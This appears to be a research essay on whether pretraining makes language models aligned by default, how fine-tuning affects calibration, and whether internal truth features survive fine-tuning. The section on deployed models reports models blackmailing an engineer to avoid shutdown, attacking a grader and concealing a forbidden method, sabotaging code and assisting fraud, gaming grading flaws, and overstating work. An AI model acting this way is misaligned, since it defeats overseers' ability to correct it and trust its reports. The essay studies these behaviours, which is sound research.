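Human writing is full of promises, apologies, accusations and advice, and a model must represent some of the norms behind them to predict what comes next. Some writers therefore expect pretraining to give models a tendency to behave well, a view called alignment by default. The Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Alignment By Default?* argues that people should expect a model trained on human text to be at least partly aligned with human values. On this view, fine-tuning mostly selects among kinds of behavior the model already learned in pretraining.

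The essay responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. It accepts that this is logically possible but considers the thesis a poor guide to language models. A system that learns only to maximize a number doesn't have to learn human norms, but a language model does in order to predict conversations.

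Minimizing the loss trains a model to know norms, but also to predict the words of people who break them. For example, to predict a letter in which a swindler asks a widow for her savings, a model needs to represent what an honest person would write, what the widow is likely to believe, and how the swindler will exploit the difference. Making the model's version of the letter more honest would raise its loss.

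Cosmos Institute considers this objection, comparing such a model to an actor who can play both a saint and a villain. It replies that fine-tuning needs this knowledge of norms, and that a model will mostly reflect ordinary human standards unless someone steers it toward something else. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) summarizes a related theory, the persona selection model, in which pretraining teaches a model many personas and fine-tuning elicits and refines one of them as the assistant.

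Some of the evidence in the essay is compatible with either view. One study it cites compared base models with their fine-tuned versions on thousands of human decisions in strategic games. In games with several rounds, the base models predicted people's decisions better by a ratio of nearly ten to one. Such games reward people for cooperating but also give them reasons to retaliate. The result shows that base models can predict how people behave, but not that they tend toward the better behavior.

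The essay also proposes a test that could refute its view. If developers could align an agent trained without any human-made data as easily as a language model, pretraining on human text would contribute little to alignment. Even if the test supported the essay's view, it would show only that pretraining makes good conduct easier to teach.

### Good conduct follows the training text

If a base model behaves like the people in its training text, developers can change its conduct without changing the loss. In 2023 Tomek Korbak and colleagues scored each sentence of the training text with a classifier and put a "good" or "bad" marker in front of it. They then trained small models, with 124 million parameters, on the marked text with ordinary cross-entropy loss.

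When the output started with the "good" marker, the average offensiveness score was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained on unmarked text. With the "bad" marker, the models tended to write toxic text. The models had learned both kinds of conduct from the same loss, and the marker selected which one they produced. But to get the labels, someone had to build a classifier and run it on the whole training set.

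*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) instead varied the discussion of AI in the training text. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on web text filtered with a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the documents. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus invented articles, stories and papers, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced temptations such as avoiding shutdown. The AI systems behaved badly in the documents for one of these models and well in those for the other.

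The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it thousands of choices between a well-behaved action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving its developers. The invented documents covered the scenarios in the "matched" questions but not those in the "new" questions, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results after supervised fine-tuning and preference training, with a prompt that told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless.

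| Training text about AI | Base model, matched questions | Base model, new questions | Fine-tuned model, matched questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Random guessing would give 50%, so ordinary web text produced only a slight preference for the better action on the matched questions. Part of this may be confusion rather than bad conduct. The model trained on ordinary text had the strongest tendency to favor an answer because of its position, and averaging over both orders pulls such a model toward 50%. Still, removing most of the text about AI made the models behave better, which suggests that web text about AI makes a model less likely to behave well when it plays an AI. This result also gives some support to alignment by default,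 because the model trained on the remaining text chose the better action more than two-thirds of the time.

The added good examples still helped after fine-tuning, but less. The gap between the first and last rows fell from 36 percentage points to 25. The fine-tuned model with added bad examples behaved better than the ordinary one, perhaps because it had learned to recognize the behavior that fine-tuning discouraged. But when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining, the fine-tuned models still chose the misaligned action 42% to 43% of the time.

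Getting good conduct from these models took as much work as producing the text that taught it. The researchers generated almost 15 million documents, and the added good examples lowered average scores on tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points. A less resource-intensive version, which used 500 million tokens of good examples at the very end of pretraining, worked nearly as well. After fine-tuning, that model had a misalignment rate of 15% without a special prompt, compared with 13% when the examples were present throughout pretraining.

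The study's main weakness is that the documents closely resembled the test. Each matched question had about 2,800 documents describing an AI making the right choice in a similar scenario. The new questions had no such documents, but they covered the same kinds of risk. Novels rewritten to include a kind AI companion had much less effect. The test also used a choice between two written options, which is far easier than behaving well through a long task.

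### Does the effect carry over to larger models?

Two AI companies have tested the idea on their own models, with different results. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, from March 2026, used a model about the size of its o4-mini. After the main part of pretraining and before fine-tuning, the researchers added a midtraining stage, in which they trained the model on 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. They then trained it to reason with supervised examples and reinforcement learning on checkable answers, but left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents.

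On Tice and colleagues' questions, the models ranked as expected, but the differences were smaller. In most tests of ordinary conversation, the good and bad documents had similar effects, and models with either kind did at least as well as models with neither. In tests where the model acted as an agent, the results did not differ significantly on average. OpenAI suggests that documents of either kind may help simply by drawing the model's attention to alignment.

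Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that safety training had consisted mostly of chats, so a model acting as an agent fell back on what it had learned in pretraining and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a similar test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

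Anthropic cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow and on stories about admirable AI systems. Such improvements persisted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic's documents explained the reasons for good behavior and described a whole character, while OpenAI reused one set of invented scenarios. This may explain why their results differed, but the companies also used different models, fine-tuning and tests.

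Other papers also report that text about AI can shape a model's later behavior. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites a finding that models exploit flaws in their grading more often after training on documents that say language models do so, and less often after training on documents that say the opposite. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical fine-tuning can adopt different values, depending on which description of their intended behavior they were trained on beforehand.

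### Endorsing a rule without following it

An experiment by Baines, Bostock and colleagues distinguishes especially clearly between knowing a norm and acting on it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) describes an invented world in which an AI assigns trading runs to ships' crews. Under its charter, the AI must favor crews with less recent work, regardless of price, but it could instead pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained the model GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice.

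When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with ones in which the dispatcher broke the charter to save money. The new model followed the charter only 13% of the time. Yet its answers in conversation showed about as much knowledge of the charter, and as much stated preference for it, as the first model's did, so an interview could not have shown which model would follow the charter.

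Like adherence to the charter, profit-seeking was fragile. A model trained on documents about dispatchers who seek profit made profit-seeking choices 92% of the time, but only 46% after the opposite change. In another experiment, which used a different model and reinforcement learning, the model sometimes quoted phrases from the charter in its reasoning just before choosing the cheaper crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or ignored them.

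The documents had some effect beyond the examples. When the fine-tuning examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not been trained on documents about the charter. But these are simple decisions in an artificial world, and Baines and colleagues ran most conditions only once.

### Misconduct in deployed models

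The sceptics' strongest evidence comes from models that people already use. Cosmos Institute reports complaints that leading models oversell unfinished work, cheat on tasks that are hard to check and play down problems in their output. It also lists incidents from Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos. In one, the model attacked the system grading its code after that system rejected its work. In rare cases, it reached an answer by a forbidden method, then solved the problem again by a permitted one to avoid detection.

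*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of leading models that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. Subtler failures can affect the probabilities a model states. Qureshi, describing research by Owain Evans, reports that when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Mentioning Google or OpenAI had no such effect. Evans considers current alignment methods a success for chatbots, but far from reliable enough for more powerful systems.

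Cosmos Institute replies that people also cut corners and conceal mistakes when they have too much work and too little supervision. It argues that these failures look more like inherited human habits than the pursuit of an alien goal, and that better instructions and review could reduce them. This may be right, but it weakens the case for relying on the default, because if models inherit the full range of human conduct, they will also inherit the habit of cheating when nobody is checking.

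All these models had extensive fine-tuning, so we can't tell from their failures what the pretraining loss does by itself. Kutasov and colleagues traced the blackmail largely to pretraining, but training that rewards a model for passing checks could also teach it to cheat. Testing the same model before and after that training would help separate the two explanations. If models learn to cheat by copying people, a base model prompted to act as an overworked programmer should already cheat.

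## How fine-tuning changes calibration

Researchers have compared many models' calibration before and after fine-tuning. For training with rewards, a formula predicts how the probabilities should change. It implies that even accurate rewards can make a calibrated model overconfident.

### How a reward changes a probability

Preference training and reinforcement learning on checkable answers both raise the probability of answers that earn a high reward. To keep the model from changing too much, developers usually subtract a penalty and maximize

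E[r(x)] − β KL(π‖π₀).

Here r(x) is the reward for the answer x, π₀ is the model before this training, π is the model after it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the distribution that maximizes this total:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof in *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) rewrites the total as β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). Only the second term depends on π, and it is highest when π equals π*.

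Suppose a base model gives answer A a probability of 60% and answer B 40%, and A is right on 60% of such questions. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's on all of them and β is 0.5, training multiplies the odds of A by e^(1/0.5), or 7.4. The odds rise from 1.5 to 11.1, so the probability of A rises to 92%. But the model hasn't learned to tell which questions A is right on, and A is still right on only 60% of them.

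| β | Probability of A | How often A is right | Cross-entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 60% | 60% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 71% | 60% | 0.70 |
| 1 | 80% | 60% | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 60% | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 99% | 60% | 1.77 |

Without the penalty, all the probability ends up on the answer with the highest reward, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They stress that this would happen even if the reward perfectly captured what people want, because keeping other answers possible does not increase the reward.

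A grader that never makes a mistake can have the same effect. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, as in reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Over questions that the model can't tell apart, answer A gets an average reward of 0.6 and answer B gets 0.4. The difference is only 0.2, but if β is 0.1, it again multiplies the odds of A by e², and the model again ends up giving A a probability of 92%.

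Preference training can lose information that the reward model has. Developers usually train a reward model with cross-entropy, a proper loss, to predict which of two answers people chose. If 70% of people prefer answer A, an accurate reward model gives A an advantage of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A model that started with even odds would end up choosing A 70% of the time if β were 1. If β were 0.1, it would choose A 99.98% of the time, and its answers would barely reflect the disagreement among people.

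The formula describes the best possible result of this training, but real training runs may stop well short of it, so finding out how much they change a model's calibration requires experiments.

### Supervised fine-tuning keeps the loss but changes the text

Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, so it still rewards accurate probabilities, but these are now probabilities of what the writers of the example answers would say. Wagner and Abend illustrate this with a biased coin. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, anyone asked to predict the next toss should always say "heads". A model trained on such predictions will learn to say "heads" with a probability close to 100%, which makes it perfectly calibrated about the predictions but badly calibrated about the coin. If the examples instead recorded how the tosses came out, the same loss would push that probability toward 60%.

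Fine-tuning examples are also few and narrow compared with pretraining text. Developers often train on them several times, which can produce the overconfidence found in image classifiers trained repeatedly on the same images. A low loss on a few thousand examples also does little to constrain the model's probabilities for other kinds of questions.

The few direct comparisons suggest that supervised fine-tuning harms calibration less than preference training does. In the Mistral models that Nakkiran and colleagues compared, most of the miscalibration appeared with DPO.

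### Preference training and its repair

GPT-4, an early and prominent example, became less well calibrated after fine-tuning with RLHF. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base and RLHF models did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions, so lost ability doesn't explain the change.

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the problem to preference collapse, in which a model favors the preferred answer more strongly than people do, as in the example where a 70% preference became 99.98%. They argue that this effect extends to questions outside the preference data, so that on a multiple-choice question the model puts nearly all its probability on one option, whether or not that option is correct.

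To repair calibration, they gave four preference-trained models a short round of supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, using cross-entropy on the letter of the correct answer. The table shows the ECE on other questions from the same three datasets and on a fourth dataset not used in the training, with temperature scaling for comparison.

| Model | Same datasets: before | Temperature scaling | Repaired | New dataset: before | Temperature scaling | Repaired |
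|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 0.085 | 0.022 | 0.033 |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 0.133 | 0.116 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.132 | 0.099 | 0.042 |

Adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference, so the proper loss seems to account for most of the improvement in calibration. The repaired models also kept most of the gains from preference training. GPT-4 preferred their replies to those of the original models between 46% and 62% of the time, depending on the model.

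On the new dataset, however, temperature scaling did as well as the repair for one model and better for another. Xiao and colleagues chose these four models partly because they were poorly calibrated, and left out Meta's own fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was already decent. So preference training doesn't always seriously damage calibration.

A more extensive version of the repair also trained the models to predict the text of the questions. It raised the Tulu model's accuracy on the familiar datasets from 62% to 83%, but the model's ECE was 0.090 even with the explicit penalty. On the new dataset, accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%, so most of the gain was specific to the training datasets.

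Xiao and colleagues explain the higher error by proposing an accuracy threshold above which a model can't be perfectly calibrated. Accuracy and calibration don't conflict in principle, because replacing a model's confidence in its top answer with how often answers given with that confidence are correct normally leaves the answer unchanged. If such a threshold exists, it must therefore come from limits on what the model can represent or learn.

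### When nearly every answer gets the same confidence

In a broader comparison, Müller and colleagues tested base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from five companies. They had each model answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter and recorded the probability it gave each letter. Instruction tuning worsened calibration in most model families. Many of the tuned models put almost all their probability on one letter for nearly every question, an effect the researchers call polarization. Mistral's models were the main exception.

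Polarization can be worse than ordinary overconfidence because relabeling can't always correct it. If a model gives 92% wherever it should give 60%, and 97% wherever it should give 80%, relabeling 92% as 60% and 97% as 80% recovers the correct numbers. But if it gives 100% in both cases, its confidence no longer distinguishes them. The ECE can miss this failure, because a model that gives every answer the same confidence has an ECE of zero if that confidence matches its accuracy.

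The reasoning models fell into two groups. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral tended to commit to one option early in their reasoning, and their final probabilities were polarized toward 0 and 1. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 considered several options at length, and their calibration was about as good as that of their base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that the companies' training methods explain the difference, but they could not test this because the companies have not published enough detail about them. The results show that a model can still have informative probabilities after extensive fine-tuning.

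### Reward models that prefer confident wording

Preference training can also change the confidence that a model states in words. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to answer commonsense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Two models with only supervised fine-tuning used a wide range of ratings. Versions of the same models with further preference training mostly gave high ratings.

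To find the cause, the researchers took pairs of replies in which one was known to be better, and added a random confidence rating to each, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3). They then checked which reply earned the higher reward from ArmoRM, a conventional reward model, and from Tulu-2-DPO, a chatbot trained with DPO that can also serve as a reward model.

| Test | ArmoRM | Tulu-2-DPO |
|---|---|---|
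| Prefers the better reply, with no ratings | 92% | 75% |
| Prefers the better reply when it has a low rating and the worse reply has a high one | 41% | 64% |
| Prefers the high rating when both copies are the better reply | 97% | 60% |
| Prefers the high rating when both copies are the worse reply | 87% | 59% |

The reward model ArmoRM rewarded high confidence ratings even when the answer was bad, and a high rating often outweighed the quality of the answer. Under the formula for reward training, a constant reward for high ratings makes them more likely after every answer, right or wrong. The bias was much weaker in Tulu-2-DPO, so its size probably varies a lot between reward models.

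Leng and colleagues tried two fixes, one of which was to train the reward model on extra examples so that it scores good replies higher when they state high confidence and bad replies higher when they state low confidence. When Llama3-8B was trained with this reward model instead of the ordinary one, its calibration error on grade-school math problems was 6.4 percentage points lower and its accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

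The other repair leaves the reward model alone and removes the rating before scoring the reply. If the reply earns r, recent replies have earned an average of m, and the model stated a confidence of s on a scale from 0 to 1, the training uses

r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5).

If r is 2 and m is 1, a stated confidence of 0.9 raises the reward to 2.8, while 0.1 lowers it to 1.2. If r is 0 and m is still 1, a confidence of 0.9 lowers the reward to −0.8, and 0.1 raises it to 0.8. Both fixes led to lower calibration error than ordinary preference training.

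Like absolute error, this formula still doesn't reward exact probabilities. The adjustment is linear in s, so a model gets the highest expected reward by stating 1 when its reply is expected to be above average and 0 when it is expected to be below average. A reward based on a proper loss could teach a model to state 70% when it is right 70% of the time, but this repair can only teach it when to sound confident or doubtful.

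### Rewarding agreement with the user

Preference training may also make models sycophantic. If a model learns to agree with users' false claims, its confidence might become less accurate in general. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested this by training Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic. The reward was 1 for agreeing with a wrong answer in the prompt, -1 for contradicting it, and 0.2 for hedging. Confident language added up to 0.5. A control model received supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 trivia questions with correct answers.

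On 1,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions, the ECE was 0.097 for the original model, 0.099 for the control and 0.103 for the sycophantic model. A difference as large as that between the original and sycophantic models would arise by chance about 38% of the time. The experiment therefore found no clear effect, even though the paper's title uses the word "collapse". After recalibration on held-out questions, the sycophantic model's error (0.042) was close to the control's (0.037) and lower than the original's (0.060), so the training did no obvious lasting damage.

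The test was also too weak to rule out an effect. Training lasted only 750 steps, and the original model already had some resistance to sycophancy, since it corrected the false claim in two of three sample prompts before the experiment began. It had also been through instruction tuning, which may already have damaged its calibration. A better test would start from a base model and check that the training had made it sycophantic before measuring calibration.

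### Comparing three kinds of reasoning training

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared training methods under more controlled conditions, starting every run from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and using the same collection of math problems. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned from correct solutions by a stronger teacher model. In reinforcement learning, it received a reward for each correct final answer. In on-policy distillation, it wrote its own solutions and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for every token in them.

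The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model concentrated its probability on a few possible next tokens. They checked whether confidence measured before the model began reasoning helped predict which problems it would solve. They then sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a majority vote among all of them with a vote among only the most confident 10%.

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% |
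|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.59 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.53 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.32 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.64 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model was on average more confident at the start of problems it later failed. Its confidence became informative once it had settled on an approach, and it was the only trained model that the confidence-based vote helped. This fits a reward that depends only on the final answer.

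The distilled model showed the opposite pattern. Its confidence was useful early, but later in the reasoning it was more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. After supervised fine-tuning, confidence was most useful during the reasoning. Stopping low-confidence solutions early cut token use to 30% of the usual number and raised accuracy on one competition from 19% to 27%.

These results concern ranking rather than calibration. The confidence measure taken before reasoning depends only on the first token of the reply, which may reflect a habitual opening phrase more than a judgment about the problem. Two of the four test sets are exams with only 30 problems each. Still, the comparison shows that one number can't describe a reasoning model's confidence, because the same training can make confidence misleading at the start of a solution and useful at the end.

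### Does the probability of "yes" still mean belief?

The most important objection to this evidence is that fine-tuning may change what the probabilities mean without damaging what the model has learned. When a base model gives "yes" a probability of 60%, that number is a prediction of how the text will continue, and with a suitable prompt, it is also a fair estimate of how likely "yes" is to be true. Training on rewards instead favors whichever answer has the highest expected reward. If the model's estimate is that "yes" is 60% likely to be true, its best policy is to answer "yes" every time. It then gives "yes" a probability of 100%, even though its estimate that "yes" is true is still 60%.

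Most users would want a model to always give the likelier answer. If "yes" is correct for 60% of questions, a model that always answers "yes" is right 60% of the time, but one that answers "yes" at random 60% of the time and "no" otherwise is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Wagner and Abend distinguish three distributions: how a text would continue, which response is best, and how likely an event is. They argue that researchers often assume these should match, though nothing guarantees it. On this view, a calibration plot of a fine-tuned model's token probabilities compares how the model chooses a response with how often an event occurs.

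If the objection is right, the model's uncertainty may survive somewhere else, and some evidence suggests it does. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) recalibrated the token probabilities of several fine-tuned models. GPT-4o's ECE afterward was at most 4.8% on every benchmark tested, so its probabilities must still have carried information about its errors. But in one broad test, GPT-4o gave a raw confidence of exactly 100% on 22.7% of the questions, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini did so on 45.7%. Recalibration that uses only raw confidence must assign the same new confidence to all of a model's 100% answers.

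In Müller and colleagues' tests on long science answers, agreement among sampled answers remained informative when token probabilities and stated confidence did not. They suggest this is because agreement compares independent attempts instead of estimating confidence from a single one. A model that has just reasoned its way to B will give the letter B a high probability, even if half of its other attempts would have reached C.

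Reward training can affect agreement between samples, though. The formula applies to whole answers, so in the two-option example, the share of samples that answer A would also rise from 60% to 92%. This would be consistent with the overconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues measured in many fine-tuned models.

The most direct test is to ask the model to state a probability. Always saying 100% isn't the best answer to "How sure are you?", so a model that has kept its knowledge and answers honestly should give a good estimate. But Leng and colleagues found that preference training inflated stated confidence too. Müller and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models mostly repeated a few high numbers, which were unrelated to whether the answers were right, though some reasoning models did slightly better. So a change in the meaning of token probabilities can't be the whole explanation for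 poor calibration after fine-tuning.

The best commercial models do much better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to answer 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and to state the probability that each answer was right. The questions covered spatial reasoning, calculation, the exact wording of famous books, and facts a model could hardly know, such as the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The score is the average squared loss. Guessing at random and always stating 25% would score 0.1875.

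Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the models scored worse than the random guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 because it was often 80% to 100% confident in wrong answers.

Part of the top models' success comes from knowing more answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 82.7% of the questions, so it could have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. The volunteer was right on only 70.5%, and the same strategy would have scored 0.208. The volunteer's confidence therefore separated right answers from wrong ones much better than Gemini's did. Even so, fine-tuned models can state useful probabilities, since these models had all been fine-tuned and the best of them did.

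Models can also be far too confident about what they can do. In August 2026, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open geometry conjectures that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two sessions (*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, 2026). They excluded 13, mostly because the conjecture was already settled or the statement was flawed. The model then worked on the problems for about three weeks, with several copies running in parallel.

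| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0% |

The model's stated chance of success averaged 61.7%, but it solved nine of the 87 problems (10.3%). Its squared loss was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% every time. Its estimates still tended to be higher for the problems it solved (AUROC 0.71). It solved 24% of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 7% of the rest.

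The model chose the problems itself, so the study can't show how it would judge problems it thought it was unlikely to succeed on. Its overconfidence still counts as miscalibration, because calibration applies to each stated probability separately.

The results may differ from ConfidenceBench's because the questions are of a different kind. Many texts contain a question followed by its answer, but hardly any record whether a particular AI system went on to prove a particular conjecture, so minimizing the pretraining loss would have trained the model very little for this kind of forecast.

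## How fine-tuning changes internal knowledge and truth features

When a fine-tuned model overstates its confidence or invents an answer, fine-tuning may have destroyed something the model learned in pretraining, or it may have changed only what the model says. Developers can read surviving knowledge with a probe or get the model to express it again with a little training, but they would have to reteach lost knowledge. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) examines the superficial alignment hypothesis, a popular view that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it the format and style of its answers.

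There is some reason to expect fine-tuning to preserve a model's internal distinction between true and false statements, because gradient descent reduces the fine-tuning loss, and erasing the distinction would rarely help with that. But damaging the distinction may not raise the loss either, so fine-tuning for an unrelated purpose could damage it by accident.

### Reusing a base-model probe

In the main test, researchers train a probe on the base model's activations and apply it, unchanged, to the fine-tuned model. They compare its accuracy with that of a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model's activations.

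| Base model's probe | New probe | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| works | works | The feature is still there, in much the same form. |
| fails | works | The information is still there, but in a different form. |
| fails | fails | The information is gone, or a linear probe can no longer find it. |

As with any probe, success doesn't show that the model uses the feature when it answers. A probe that only detects certain words would also succeed, because both models receive the same words.

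### Simple facts and the truth direction survive

Du, Li and colleagues (*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, 2025) ran this test on three versions of Llama-3.1-8B: the base model, one with only supervised fine-tuning, and Meta's fully fine-tuned Instruct model. They trained each probe on five sets of true and false statements and tested it on a sixth. The table shows the accuracy of each fine-tuned model's own probe and of the base model's probe.

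| Test statements | Supervised only: own probe | Base probe | Instruct: own probe | Base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 85% | 85% | 95% | 96% |
| Spanish–English translations | 98% | 99% | 95% | 99% |
| Inventors | 92% | 93% | 89% | 92% |
| Animal classes | 96% | 96% | 99% | 96% |
| Chemical symbols | 95% | 97% | 96% | 95% |
| General facts | 78% | 78% | 82% | 81% |

The old probe did at most 2.3 percentage points worse than the new one, and in eight of the twelve comparisons it did slightly better. Adding the base model's truth direction to a fine-tuned model's activations also switched answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE" about as effectively as adding the fine-tuned model's own direction.

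However, each prompt contained four labeled examples, and the probe read the activations at the last token, just before the model answered "TRUE" or "FALSE". The direction may therefore partly represent the word the model is about to output.

Du and colleagues also looked for where the models store facts. They gave a model a false statement, such as "The city of Seattle is in France", and replaced its activations at one word and one layer with those from "The city of Paris is in France". If this moved the answer toward "TRUE", that place helped store or retrieve the fact. The resulting maps for the base and fine-tuned Llama models were almost identical, with correlations of about 0.98 or higher. Activations from the base model nearly always worked when inserted into a fine-tuned one, but the reverse often failed. Fine-tuning seems to have kept the old representations of facts and added new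 ones.

Fine-tuning changed refusal much more than it changed truth and knowledge. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction from it only cut this to 95%. This makes sense because the base model refused only 21% of these requests, so fine-tuning had to build most of the behavior, whereas truth and knowledge had already helped the model predict text during pretraining.

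The study didn't find what makes fine-tuned models overconfident. One candidate was the entropy neurons, which make a model's probabilities sharper or flatter without changing their order, much like a temperature setting. These neurons were nearly the same before and after fine-tuning.

### A direction can rotate without breaking a probe

A probe can keep working even when the direction it relies on has moved. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models to detect harmful requests, then tested them on two successors of each model: its chat version and a version that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1.

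The direction from safe to harmful requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the AUROC of the old probes changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. If such a direction rotates by an angle θ and nothing else changes, an old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between the two groups, which is 82% at 35°. In the DeepSeek versions, the probes kept more, between 88% and 98%. Part of the rotation was probably toward directions in which the requests hardly differ, and such a change cannot move many requests across the probe's boundary.

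Tsatsos also tested whether the probes only recognized alarming words. The training set contrasts requests such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" On these, the probes' AUROC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher than that of a classifier that used only the text. On requests from other sources, the advantage was as small as 0.03, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. So part of what survived fine-tuning was sensitivity to how a request sounds.

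### Losing the ability to admit ignorance

Supervised fine-tuning can make a model say "I don't know" less often without erasing its internal information about which questions it can't answer. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a set of factual questions, and the model then admitted ignorance much less often. Probes they had trained before the fine-tuning could still distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions using the fine-tuned model's activations.

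Training the model for only 60 steps on examples of admitting ignorance restored much of the behavior. This is weak evidence that the knowledge had survived, because the examples could have taught the behavior again. In a second, more convincing repair, the researchers returned the neurons most important for admitting ignorance to their earlier values, with small adjustments, which changed about 20% of the parameters. On questions about concepts that don't exist, the model's score for spotting unanswerable questions rose from 35% to 72%. Its accuracy on the task it had just learned fell only from 30.7% to 30.3%.

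The starting model had already been through Meta's full fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that this knowledge can survive another round of training, but not that pretraining created it.

### The link between knowledge and answers can improve or worsen

Fine-tuning can also help a model express what it represents. Laubrock compared six base models with their fine-tuned versions on statements with and without "not". Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several of the base models gave poor answers until they were fine-tuned.

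Fine-tuning had the opposite effect on another task. Laubrock asked the same models whether a person or an AI had written each of a set of German texts. Probes again separated the two groups well, but the models' answers did not, and fine-tuning made the answers worse on average. Sensitivity, the distance between the evidence for the two groups in standard deviations, fell by 0.34. Some models scored the human texts as more AI-like than the AI texts, which a general bias toward answering "human" cannot explain.

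To locate this change, Laubrock swapped activations between versions of the same model from before and after supervised fine-tuning. From the middle layers on, the activations that carried the change were at the question and answer positions that follow the text. So the models still represented the text in much the same way, but used that representation differently when answering. The parameters responsible were in the early layers, so fine-tuning had not simply adjusted the style of the output in the last layers.

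Adding only 2,000 correctly labeled news texts to the fine-tuning data improved a model's answers about newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its answers about chat messages. Correct labels in one area can therefore teach a model to use its internal knowledge incorrectly in another.

### Sycophantic lies move away from other falsehoods

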